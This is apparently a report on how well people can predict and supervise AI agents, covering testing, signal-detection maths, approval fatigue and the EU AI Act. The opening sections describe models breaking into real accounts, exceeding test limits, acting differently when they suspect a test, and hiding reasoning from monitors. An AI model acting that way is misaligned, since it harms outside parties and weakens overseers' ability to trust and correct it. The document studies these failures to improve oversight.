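An average failure rate would not have helped predict these incidents. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which a model might have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or roughly one in 23,500. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the worst one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the 141,000 runs presumably never involved similar conditions. A forecast of "no incident" would therefore have been right for almost every run but badly wrong under the conditions of the worst incident.

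The outcome of a single incident could mislead people about how a model would usually behave. An internal research model broke into outside accounts, identified them as real and stopped. In most of the researchers' replays of the run, the model carried on attacking.

Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs in the rebuilt settings. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would do on a real network.

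Mythos 5 had also caused harm in a separate AISI exercise, where the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise five times would have had about a 30 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the test. If they behaved better because they noticed the test, the improvement may disappear in real use, whereas an improvement from training should last.

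In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 reasoned in much the same way on a real network. Good behaviour is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested.

### People under observation

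People also change their behaviour when someone is watching, though researchers disagree about how much. This is usually called the Hawthorne effect, after experiments that began in the 1920s at Western Electric's Hawthorne Works near Chicago. In the familiar story, output rose whenever researchers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

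In *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?* (2011), Levitt and List analysed the recovered data from the plant's lighting experiments. They found that the story that changing the lights raised workers' output was largely a myth. The original experimenters had changed the lights on Sundays, and output tended to rise on Mondays anyway. Levitt and List did find hints of a subtler effect. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne reviewed 19 studies in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (2014) and concluded that taking part in research can change people's behaviour, but that little is certain about when this happens or how large the change is.

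In some settings, people behave very differently when they are being watched. Srigley and colleagues (2014) electronically counted uses of hand-hygiene dispensers in a hospital and found that staff used them about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An inspector who relied on the audits would have greatly overestimated how often staff cleaned their hands at other times.

But the inspector would at least know which way to correct the figure, because hardly anyone washes their hands less when watched. OpenAI has found that its agents also change their behaviour under observation. They wrote noticeably less of their reasoning once they knew that a monitor was watching, 凤凰网 reports. The cause may not be the same as in people, and results from the tests of Claude and OpenAI models conflict on whether models behave better or worse when tested.

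Supervisors also know things about people that they don't know about AI systems. A pilot in a simulator can't be hurt, but a flight examiner still learns from the session because the examiner has a good idea of what pilots want and knows that they don't mistake a real flight for a simulated one. The pilot who passes the test is also the one who flies the plane, whereas a company may replace its AI model with a new version a month after testing it.

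The argument about world models also applies to the pilot, since many combinations of beliefs and goals would fit a good record in the simulator. The examiner dismisses most of them because of what he knows about people in general. Supervisors tend to rely on the same knowledge of people when they judge an AI, and it led them to predict GPT-4o's choices in economic games wrongly.

How much this knowledge helps is still partly a guess, because none of these studies showed observers a person and an AI working while monitored and asked them to predict what each would do unmonitored. A hospital could run such a test with hand-washing records for the staff and activity logs for a software agent.

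### Widening what a forecast covers

Since the security incidents came from a combination of conditions, a tester should vary conditions together as well as one at a time. For the database agent, the conditions might include a failed backup, a missing permission, conflicting instructions, a slow tool, an unfamiliar table and a task with no permitted solution. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 64 combinations, but six well-chosen set-ups are enough to test every pair of settings together at least once. Each set-up needs several runs, because an agent may behave badly in only some of them. Anthropic has added a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests, and expects that other gaps remain.

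The tester can also vary what the agent reads about the test. One version of a job might give no hint of a test, another might mention an evaluation, and a third might state the evaluation's purpose. If the results differ, the test record is a poor substitute for a record of real use. If they don't, the agent may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have suspected a test in all three versions.

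Only real use can settle that question. Before switching to a new version of the agent, the company can replay last month's requests on a copy of the database, where mistakes do no damage. After the switch, staff should check a random sample of live jobs, including ones nobody complained about, and compare the failure rate with the one from the tests. The replayed requests have to be recent. Researchers at OpenAI point out that people's use of AI has changed a good deal in a few years, so old conversations may not reveal the failures that occur now.

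A forecast should also state which jobs it covers, because the jobs outside the tested range can easily dominate the risk. Suppose tests have shown that the agent probably fails on no more than 1 per cent of ordinary jobs. If 5 per cent of next year's jobs will be of a kind nobody has tested, all of those could fail, and the upper limit for the whole year is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

Testing additional ordinary jobs could never bring the limit for the year below 5 per cent. A test of 60 of the unusual jobs with no failures would put the upper limit on their failure rate at about 5 per cent and lower the limit for the year to roughly 1.2 per cent.

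The company could then write the forecast as "no more than about 1 per cent of jobs will fail if the backup works and the agent has handled this type of table before". It could give a separate figure for the unusual jobs it has tested and no figure for those it hasn't. Before each job starts, software can check the backup and the type of table, and send any job that fails either check to a person.

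## What lower predictability does to human monitoring

When software sends a doubtful job to a person, that person has to notice a sign of trouble, judge whether the job is heading for failure, and act before the harm is done. An AI that is hard to predict mainly makes the judgement harder. But a good forecast doesn't help a supervisor who never looks at the run or who understands it too late to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) assesses oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which watching alone does not do.

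### Noticing a sign

People who use coding agents rarely watch them work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits before a run, planned with the agent and reviewed the code afterwards, but most never chose to read the agent's reasoning while it worked. Some suspected trouble when a run took unusually long or a conversation had many turns. Neither is a reliable sign, because agents can use very different amounts of computing on the same question from one run to the next.

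These developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so watching would often have been a waste of time. But many took shortcuts when they reviewed the work, treating the agent's plan as a record of what it had done and passing tests as proof that the code was right. One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. That confidence may be misplaced, since the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested usually made the same forecasts, and most of those were wrong.

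In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people notice a fault when nothing points to it. Each of 36 participants completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct on two tasks. On two others, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail. On the remaining two, it had a silent fault, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

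Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39 per cent. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and beginners 17 per cent, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no significant difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. This doesn't prove that slower reviews would have caught more, because fixing a fault also takes time.

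A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came directly after a task whose checks had failed. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. The size of the drop is uncertain, because only six people contributed to the last figure and some faults were much harder than others. Any drop would be a problem for someone supervising a good agent, since most of its failures come after a series of successes.

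The experiment had no human benchmark, so participants might have missed just as many faults in a colleague's code. It is evidence that silent faults are hard to notice, but not that AI makes them harder to notice.

A better display may not help people judge an agent's work more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants checking the work of an agent that operates a computer missed small but important errors in its long log of steps. People found errors faster and felt more confident with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but the display had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

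### Judging whether failure is coming

A supervisor who notices something odd has to decide whether it means failure. Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse such decisions, distinguishes between how well a person can tell danger from safety and how readily they raise the alarm.

The hit rate is the share of failing runs that the supervisor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs that they flag by mistake. The theory assumes that every run gives the supervisor some impression of danger, and that they raise the alarm when this impression passes a threshold. Failing runs give stronger impressions on average, but the bell curves for failing and successful runs overlap. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

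d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If d′ is 0, the supervisor can't tell the runs apart at all. Lowering the threshold raises both rates but leaves d′ unchanged.

Kandul and colleagues did not report d′ for their lunar lander experiment, but their results are enough to calculate it. When students knew who was flying, they flagged 54.2 per cent of the AI's failures and wrongly flagged 38.4 per cent of its successes:

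d′ = z(0.542) − z(0.384) = 0.105 + 0.295 = 0.40

For the human pilot, the rates were 65.9 and 30.2 per cent, and d′ was 0.93. (Both values are probably a little too low, because they combine students who had different thresholds.)

Suppose supervisors with the same rates watch 1,000 runs by each operator, and 50 of each operator's runs will fail.

| | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (%) | 54.2 | 65.9 |
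| False-alarm rate (%) | 38.4 | 30.2 |
| d′ | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| Failures caught, out of 50 | 27 | 33 |
| False alarms, out of 950 successful runs | 365 | 287 |
| Share of alarms that are real (%) | 7 | 10 |

The supervisors miss almost half of the AI's failures, but the false alarms may be the greater burden. For each failure they catch, the supervisors interrupt more than 13 good runs by the AI, compared with about nine by the human operator. Even with the human operator, nine out of ten alarms are false because failures are rare.

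These figures assume that the students' rates would stay the same when failures become rare, but a supervisor who knew that only one run in 20 fails would probably want stronger evidence before flagging one. Suppose they flagged only 5 per cent of good runs. With the same values of d′, they would catch about 11 per cent of the AI's failures and 24 per cent of the human's, or about five and 12 out of 50. About one alarm in ten would then be real for the AI and one in five for the human. To catch nine failures out of ten, the supervisor would have to flag 81 per cent of the AI's good runs and 64 per cent of the human's. Requiring less evidence catches more failures but interrupts more good runs, and the AI is harder to supervise than the human at any threshold.

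### When stepping in pays

The best threshold depends on the costs. Suppose stepping in costs C, whether or not the alarm was real, and always prevents the failure. A failure that nobody prevents costs L. Acting on an alarm is then worthwhile if

P(failure | alarm) × L > C

which is the same as saying that L/C must be greater than the number of alarms per failure caught. For the AI, that number is 392/27.1, or about 14.5. For the human, it is 320/33, or about 9.7. If stopping and checking a run takes half an hour, acting on alarms about the AI pays only when a failure would take more than about seven hours to put right. For the human operator, the figure is just under five hours.

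Of the AI's runs that the supervisor lets pass, 3.8 per cent still fail, so there is also an upper limit: once a failure costs more than about 27 times as much as an intervention, it is cheaper to step in on every run. When the supervisor is monitoring a human, the limit is about 40 times.

The supervisor's forecasts are useful only between these limits. Below the lower limit, the supervisor should leave every run alone, and above the upper limit, they should check every run, however safe it looks. If stepping in prevented only half of the failures, all four limits would double.

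### Acting in time

Even a correct alarm can come too late. The supervisor has to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the agent before the harm occurs:

t(notice) + t(decide) + t(stop) < t(harm)

An agent can delete a table in less than a second, too fast for someone watching to prevent it. If it is applying the wrong rule to 10,000 records, someone who stops it after a minute may save most of them. Correcting an agent mid-run is harder than stopping it. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that giving an agent the right information midway doesn't work, so they have to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A false alarm later in a run may therefore waste more good work.

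Many agents ask for approval before they act, so supervisors can in principle take as long as they need to review each action, but people often approve actions without looking at them closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 per cent often did this for at least one of seven types of action. The share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets such as passwords to 36 per cent for using the internet or other outside services. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were not significantly more careful about its actions. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who did not know of any.

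Developers reported these habits themselves, and the comparisons don't show what caused what. Someone who approves a hundred harmless searches without reading them may be using their time well. But developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they still received, which is more worrying.

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who clicked through familiar requests and skipped reviews when short of time. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts the agent.

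Reading an approval request may not help if it leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of these, 80 involved actions that were approved automatically, and 31 involved requests that showed a command but not what it would do to the files, with some reports in both groups. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. Since people rarely report an approval that went well, these numbers don't measure how often approval fails.

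Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents gradually weakens the skills that supervision requires. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than people can review them, and someone who mainly approves work gets less practice at doing it. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. Their argument extends Bainbridge's point about industrial plants and seems plausible. But much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from people's own reports, so it is unclear how quickly people who supervise agents lose their skills.

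### Feedback from a mistaken supervisor

A supervisor's mistakes can also affect what a system does in future, because developers often train AI systems on people's ratings. A supervisor who misunderstands what a system did may reward the wrong behaviour. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes gave the hand a good rating because they thought it was holding the ball, when it was only in front of the ball.

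Lang and Forré express this mathematically. They assume that people value a run for its features, so its true value is

G = Σ λ(ω) R(ω)

where λ(ω) is how far feature ω is present and R(ω) is how much the supervisor values it. But the supervisor can only rate what they believe happened:

G_O = Σ ε(ω) R(ω)

Here ε(ω) is how far they believe the feature is present.

Suppose the supervisor of the database agent values a tidy database at 1 and a backup at 2. The agent tidies the database without making a backup, so the run is worth 1. The supervisor assumes the agent made a backup first, as a careful colleague would have, and rates the run 3. If the developers treat this as a rating of what the agent did, they will train it to skip the backup.

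Lang and Forré propose treating the rating as feedback on what the supervisor believed had happened. If the developers know that the supervisor believed there was a backup, the rating of 3 is evidence for tidying with a backup. They can't tell from that rating alone how much the backup matters, since a supervisor who valued tidiness at 3 and backups at 0 would have given the same one. They also need a rating for a run that the supervisor believed had no backup. If that rating is 1, the backup must be worth 2.

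The proposal is still theoretical. Nobody has a complete list of the features a real supervisor cares about. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but a developer would then rely on another model's estimate of what the supervisor believed.

People could also give good behaviour a bad rating because the strategy is unfamiliar. If students had rated the lunar lander AI halfway through its flights, they might have marked it down for its odd approach. Training on those ratings could then have made the AI easier to predict but worse at landing.

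Mitchell and colleagues warn that approval fatigue could make this kind of training worse over time. If developers count quick approvals as successes, a system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, and supervisors will have even less reason to look closely. They don't report a case in which this has happened.

### Choosing how to supervise

Reviewing every run makes sense when failures are very damaging, but reviewers don't catch everything. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed and reviewers caught 39 per cent of the failures, as participants did with silent faults, they would miss about 30 even after checking every run.

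Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because people tend to miss the same faults. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 75 per cent of participants fixed the silent fault in the easiest task and 8 per cent fixed the one in the hardest. With an even mix of these two faults, one reviewer would catch about 42 per cent and two working separately would catch about 55 per cent. If reviewers had the same 42 per cent chance of catching either fault, two would catch about 66 per cent.

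Checking a random sample of 100 of the 1,000 runs takes much less work than checking them all, but it would find only about five of the 50 failures, so it prevents little harm directly. It does give a rough estimate of the failure rate, and it can find failures nobody suspected. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many tasks so that developers can improve the system. Sampling is mainly useful for systemic oversight. The company can also use confidence scores to choose additional runs to check.

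Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to measure how well its supervisors perform. The share that supervisors catch estimates their hit rate, though planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. The company should also count false alarms, since a supervisor who flags everything will catch every planted error.

Approval is most useful for irreversible actions. Suppose an agent completes 20 runs a day, and each run has 40 actions, two of them irreversible. At 30 seconds per request, approving every action would take nearly seven hours, while approving only the irreversible ones would take 20 minutes. The supervisor would then have time to spend several minutes on a risky request. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

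It can be hard to tell which actions are irreversible, as with a script that deletes files. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that approval requests show whether the user could recover from the action. The supervisor could also approve the whole plan before the agent starts. This reduces the number of requests, but it protects the company only if the agent follows the plan.

Restricting what an agent can do reduces the need for approval. A sandbox is a closed environment where the agent can work without affecting anything outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced approval requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84 per cent. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and a setup mistake allowed Claude models to reach real companies' systems in the 2026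 security exercises. An agent can also stay within its permissions and still go beyond its task, for example by finding another way to do something the user has refused to allow.

Restrictions can also make failures less harmful. If the database agent could only move records to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, a wrong deletion might be as bad as five interventions instead of 30. In the calculation above, the supervisor could then leave the AI alone instead of checking every run, even though its failures would be no easier to predict.

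Some companies use a second AI model to approve an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, finds that this is often the only alternative to asking the user, who may have little control over the second model's decisions. Someone still has to find out which dangerous requests that model tends to approve.

### When a less predictable system does less harm

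A company could instead choose a system whose failures are easier to foresee, even if it fails more often, but this may be the worse choice. Suppose System A fails in 8 per cent of runs, and supervisors predict its results as well as the students predicted the human pilot's. System B fails in 4 per cent of runs, but supervisors predict its results only as well as the students predicted the AI's. Each failure that supervisors don't stop costs as much as 20 interventions.

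| Per 1,000 runs | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 80 | 40 |
| Failures caught | 53 | 22 |
| Failures missed | 27 | 18 |
| False alarms | 278 | 369 |
| Total cost, in interventions | 876 | 757 |

System B's supervisors spend more time on false alarms but miss fewer failures, and the total cost is lower. This advantage would disappear if System B failed in more than about 5.3 per cent of runs.

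It would also disappear if each of System B's failures cost about a third more than System A's. This could easily happen if System B's failures are strange as well as hard to predict. A person who tidies a database badly will probably leave some duplicates, whereas an agent might delete a table that nobody had thought to protect. If either system could cause a disaster the company would not survive, average cost is the wrong basis for the decision.

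Predictability is still valuable when the more accurate system has the lower total cost. If supervisors could predict System B as well as they predict System A, its total cost would fall from 757 to 589 interventions per 1,000 runs. The company would therefore benefit from making System B that predictable, for example by training supervisors on its past failures, as long as doing so took less staff time than 168 interventions per 1,000 runs.

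### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as deciding who gets access to education, and systems that act as safety components in regulated products. Under Article 14 of the Act, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

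The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for unexpected performance and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the risk of relying on it too much, override its decisions and stop it safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

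Article 14 thus covers noticing a problem, judging it and acting on it, but it sets no minimum hit rate or maximum number of false alarms. A system could have a stop button and well-trained supervisors who still can't tell when to press it. Technical standards may eventually provide more detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide last updated in October 2026, notes that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has come out so far, on quality management.

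The oversight duties do not apply yet. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council gave final approval in June 2026 to a law that delays the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Many agents will fall outside these duties even then. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that tidies a customer database probably wouldn't be. The paper also argues that the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to work largely without people. This would be a serious problem if the law required someone to watch every step, but Article 14 allows oversight measures to vary with a system's risks, autonomy and use. That seems to leave room for limiting what an agent can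 do and requiring approval only for its most dangerous actions.

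## Matching trust to what can be predicted

Under Article 14, supervisors should stay aware that they may rely on a system too much. To do that, they need a reasonably accurate sense of how well they can predict it, which the lunar lander students lacked. The students predicted the human pilot's landings about nine points better than the AI's, but they gave almost the same figure for both when estimating their own accuracy.

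### Missing the gap

In Kandul and colleagues' regression, the students' average estimate of their own accuracy was about 61 per cent for either pilot. Their true accuracy was about 58 per cent for the AI and 67 per cent for the human, so they judged their predictions of the AI almost correctly and underrated their predictions of the human. They wrongly thought they could predict both equally well. A supervisor who makes the same mistake will see no reason to check an AI's work more closely than a colleague's.

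The estimate for the AI may be accurate partly by luck. Without feedback, anyone who felt they were doing slightly better than a coin toss might have answered "12 out of 20" for both pilots.

Feedback might not have revealed the gap either. With 20 landings per pilot, the difference between one student's two scores has a standard error of about 15 points. If every student had been of average ability, about a third would have done at least as well on the AI's landings as on the human's by chance. One person would need about 250 predictions for each pilot before a gap of this size reached twice its standard error, so a single supervisor is unlikely to discover it from experience. An organisation could collect about that many by pooling 20 predictions per pilot from each of 13 supervisors.

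Students who were better at the game were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate. For every 10 points of landing success, students estimated their accuracy about 2 points higher. According to the regression, a student who never landed would estimate 59 per cent, and one who landed half the time would estimate about 70. Both would be right about 59 per cent of the time for the AI and 68 per cent for the human. The more skilled student's confidence would therefore be roughly justified for the human pilot and about 11 points too high for the AI.

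Few students landed near half the time, so the data give that example little support. The result is also a correlation, since the researchers didn't train some students more than others. But organisations often pick their most experienced staff to supervise an AI, and the result is a reason not to treat their confidence as evidence that they can foresee its failures.

### Measuring reliance by what people do

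How well people calibrate their trust in an AI can be measured by the difference between how often they accept its advice when it is right and when it is wrong. The overall acceptance rate can hide this difference completely. Suppose an AI advises on 100 jobs and is right about 80 of them. Three supervisors each accept its advice 80 times. When they reject it, they do the job themselves and get it right 70 per cent of the time, the same rate as without the AI.

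| Supervisor | Right advice accepted, out of 80 | Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | Difference between acceptance rates (points) | Jobs right in the end, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually spots bad advice | 76 | 16 | 75 | 90 |
| Accepts at random | 64 | 4 | 0 | 78 |
| Misled by plausible mistakes | 60 | 0 | −25 | 74 |

All three accept advice exactly as often as the AI is right, which could look like perfect calibration. Final accuracy can mislead too. The supervisor who accepts at random gets 78 jobs right, fewer than the 80 the company would get by accepting all the AI's advice without a supervisor. The company might still conclude that supervision is going well, because the supervisor gets only 70 right when working alone.

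*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people accept an AI's suggestions when they are right and when they are wrong. The study asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. When the suggestion contradicted their first choice, they switched to it 48 per cent of the time if it was right and 34 per cent if it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 per cent. The AI was right about 73 per cent of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting every suggestion.

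Recording a person's first choice helps distinguish people who relied on the AI from those who would have chosen the same answer anyway. But it may also make people less willing to change their answers than they would be in ordinary work, since participants who spent longer on their first choice were less likely to abandon it.

### Learning when an AI fails

A supervisor can learn to reject wrong advice only if the AI's mistakes have something in common that a person can notice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong. They tested how people learn this boundary by having them play a game in which an AI judged whether products on an assembly line were defective.

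Participants earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice. They could also have the computer work out the answer, which earned nothing. They had no way to judge the products themselves, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin failed. Accepting made money on average only if Marvin's chance of being right, p, was above 80 per cent, the point at which 4p exceeds 16(1 − p).

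In one version, Marvin failed on small circles. One participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and took about 45 rounds to work out that colour didn't matter. Participants earned less when Marvin's failures followed a two-part rule, such as "red squares and small circles", and generally also when the products had more visible features.

Participants found scattered errors much harder to learn. When Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the products that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of participants making the best choice rose as the game went on. When Marvin also failed on 15 per cent of the other products, that share stayed near half.

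The payoffs probably explain some of that result. With scattered errors, accepting advice outside the rule earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when those products were safe. Even participants who had learned the rule perfectly therefore had little reason to accept that advice. Each version also had only 25 participants. The researchers dropped the worst-performing quarter to remove careless participants, which makes learning look easier than it was.

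Even a person who knows everything about an AI's errors loses money on scattered ones, because they can't tell which judgements to reject. Suppose a person earns 4 cents for accepting a correct judgement and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. One AI fails on 20 products in 100, all small circles, and another fails on 10 in 100 at random. A person who knows the first AI's weakness accepts only the other 80 judgements and earns 320 cents. The best they can do with the second is accept everything, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents. The less accurate AI is more useful, although eight mistakes made while learning its weakness would cancel the advantage over the first 100 products.

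### When an update moves the errors

An update can suddenly make a supervisor's knowledge of an AI system wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* that updating an AI to a more accurate version can make the person and the AI perform worse together.

Suppose the database agent fails on the 20 jobs in every 100 that involve foreign currencies. Its supervisor checks those 20 and catches every failure. The new version handles currencies perfectly but fails on 10 other jobs, which involve merged accounts, so its accuracy rises from 80 to 90 per cent. If the supervisor still checks only the currency jobs, they will check 20 good jobs and miss all 10 failures.

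Compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one still gets right. In this example it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5 per cent. The researchers found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes tasks, and they proposed a retraining method that penalises new errors.

A company that buys its model from a developer can't retrain it this way, but it can run the old and new versions on the same past jobs and give supervisors a list of the new failures. It should run each job several times, because chance failures can look like new weaknesses. If an agent has a 90 per cent chance of success on every job and the same version runs 100 jobs twice, about nine will succeed the first time and fail the second.

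### Judging an AI by its record

Most supervisors will judge an AI partly by its recent results. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested whether people draw the same conclusions from an AI's record as from a person's. They recruited 900 people online and excluded the fastest and slowest, leaving 810. Each participant saw 24 records of eight successes and failures, and decided for each whether to count on the next result being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but some participants learned that they came from AI predictions of share prices, others that they came from human predictions, and others that they came from dice.

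Participants were more likely to count on another success after a record of mostly successes than after the mirror-image record of mostly failures. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. The gap between humans and AI was statistically significant in the main regression but not in a simpler test. Participants also reacted to streaks by the AI much as they did to streaks by a person, whereas with dice they tended to expect a streak to end.

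This doesn't show that people reacted too strongly or too weakly to the AI. They answered yes or no, so a small change in belief could reverse an answer, and Herold and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether the conclusions were correct. But treating the two records almost alike would be a mistake wherever an AI's success on one job is weaker evidence about the next than a person's would be, as in the school mathematics experiment.

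People may also credit or blame the AI for their own luck. Participants learned how many of their answers had been right, which depended largely on whether the researchers had randomly assigned them favourable or unfavourable results. They then chose an AI or a human forecaster for one more round. Among those who had seen AI records, 65 per cent of the favourable group and 47 per cent of the unfavourable group chose the AI again. Among those who had seen human records, 25 per cent of the favourable group and 12 per cent of the unfavourable group chose a human again.

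### Explanations

An explanation could help a supervisor notice that an AI has used the wrong information, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found some evidence of this when 218 people rated six job applicants. Participants saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's score for how well the applicant suited the job. Three scores were accurate and three were 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how grades, experience and other factors had affected the score.

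The charts for the wrong scores contained visible errors. In one, an applicant's final grade and English counted against them, though the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English. But participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't, and felt they understood the algorithm better. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate.

People did detect some of the errors. Their ratings differed from the wrong scores by an average of 27 points, compared with 15 points for the accurate scores. The 15-point difference is also a problem, because moving away from an accurate score makes a rating worse. The finding about explanations came from an exploratory analysis. All the wrong scores were too low, so other kinds of mistake might have a different effect.

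Spillner and colleagues compared several ways of presenting the same explanation. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's suggestion when it contradicted their first choice.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right (%) | Switched when the AI was wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48 | 34 | 14 |
| With AI experience, text explanation | 51 | 37 | 14 |
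| With AI experience, bar chart | 53 | 59 | −6 |
| Without AI experience, text explanation | 77 | 73 | 3 |

Text explanations persuaded people without AI experience to switch about three times in four, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. These subgroups are small and the analysis is exploratory, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 45 per cent of cases. Of those tested, 87 per cent missed an instruction hidden in an explanation, but it appeared in an easy case where the AI agreed with them, when people have least reason to read on.

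Some evidence suggests that explanations help. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Wang and Yin in which two of four types of explanation slightly improved people's reliance on an AI in a subject they knew fairly well. None of the four helped in a subject they knew little about. This makes sense, because a person needs some knowledge of the subject to recognise a bad reason.

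Asking supervisors to commit to their own judgement before they see the AI's advice may work better. Spillner and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures of this kind reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, though participants liked them less. A company that tries this should check whether supervisors begin to reject correct advice more often.

### Feedback on results

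Ahn and colleagues tested explanations against outcome feedback, which means showing people what really happened after each prediction. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 participants, people estimated how likely couples who had met at a speed-dating event were to want a second date. They then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. The researchers measured trust by the weight of advice:

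weight = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

If someone starts at 40 per cent, sees the AI's estimate of 80 and moves to 60, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. Feedback raised this weight in both experiments, while explanations had a smaller and less reliable effect. Feedback also made final estimates modestly more accurate, but the improvement was significant only in the first experiment.

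The detailed results suggest that feedback mainly increased people's trust in the AI, rather than helping them judge when to trust it. Among people who saw no explanations, the AI's advice improved 57 per cent of estimates with or without feedback. It worsened 21 per cent without feedback and 23 per cent with it. Feedback also made both the improvements and the errors larger. When an estimate improved, its error fell by an average of 31 per cent without feedback and 43 per cent with it. When an estimate got worse, its error grew by an average of 62 per cent without feedback and 72 per cent with it. With feedback, people moved further towards the AI's answer whether or not it was right, which helped overall because this AI was usually more accurate than they were.

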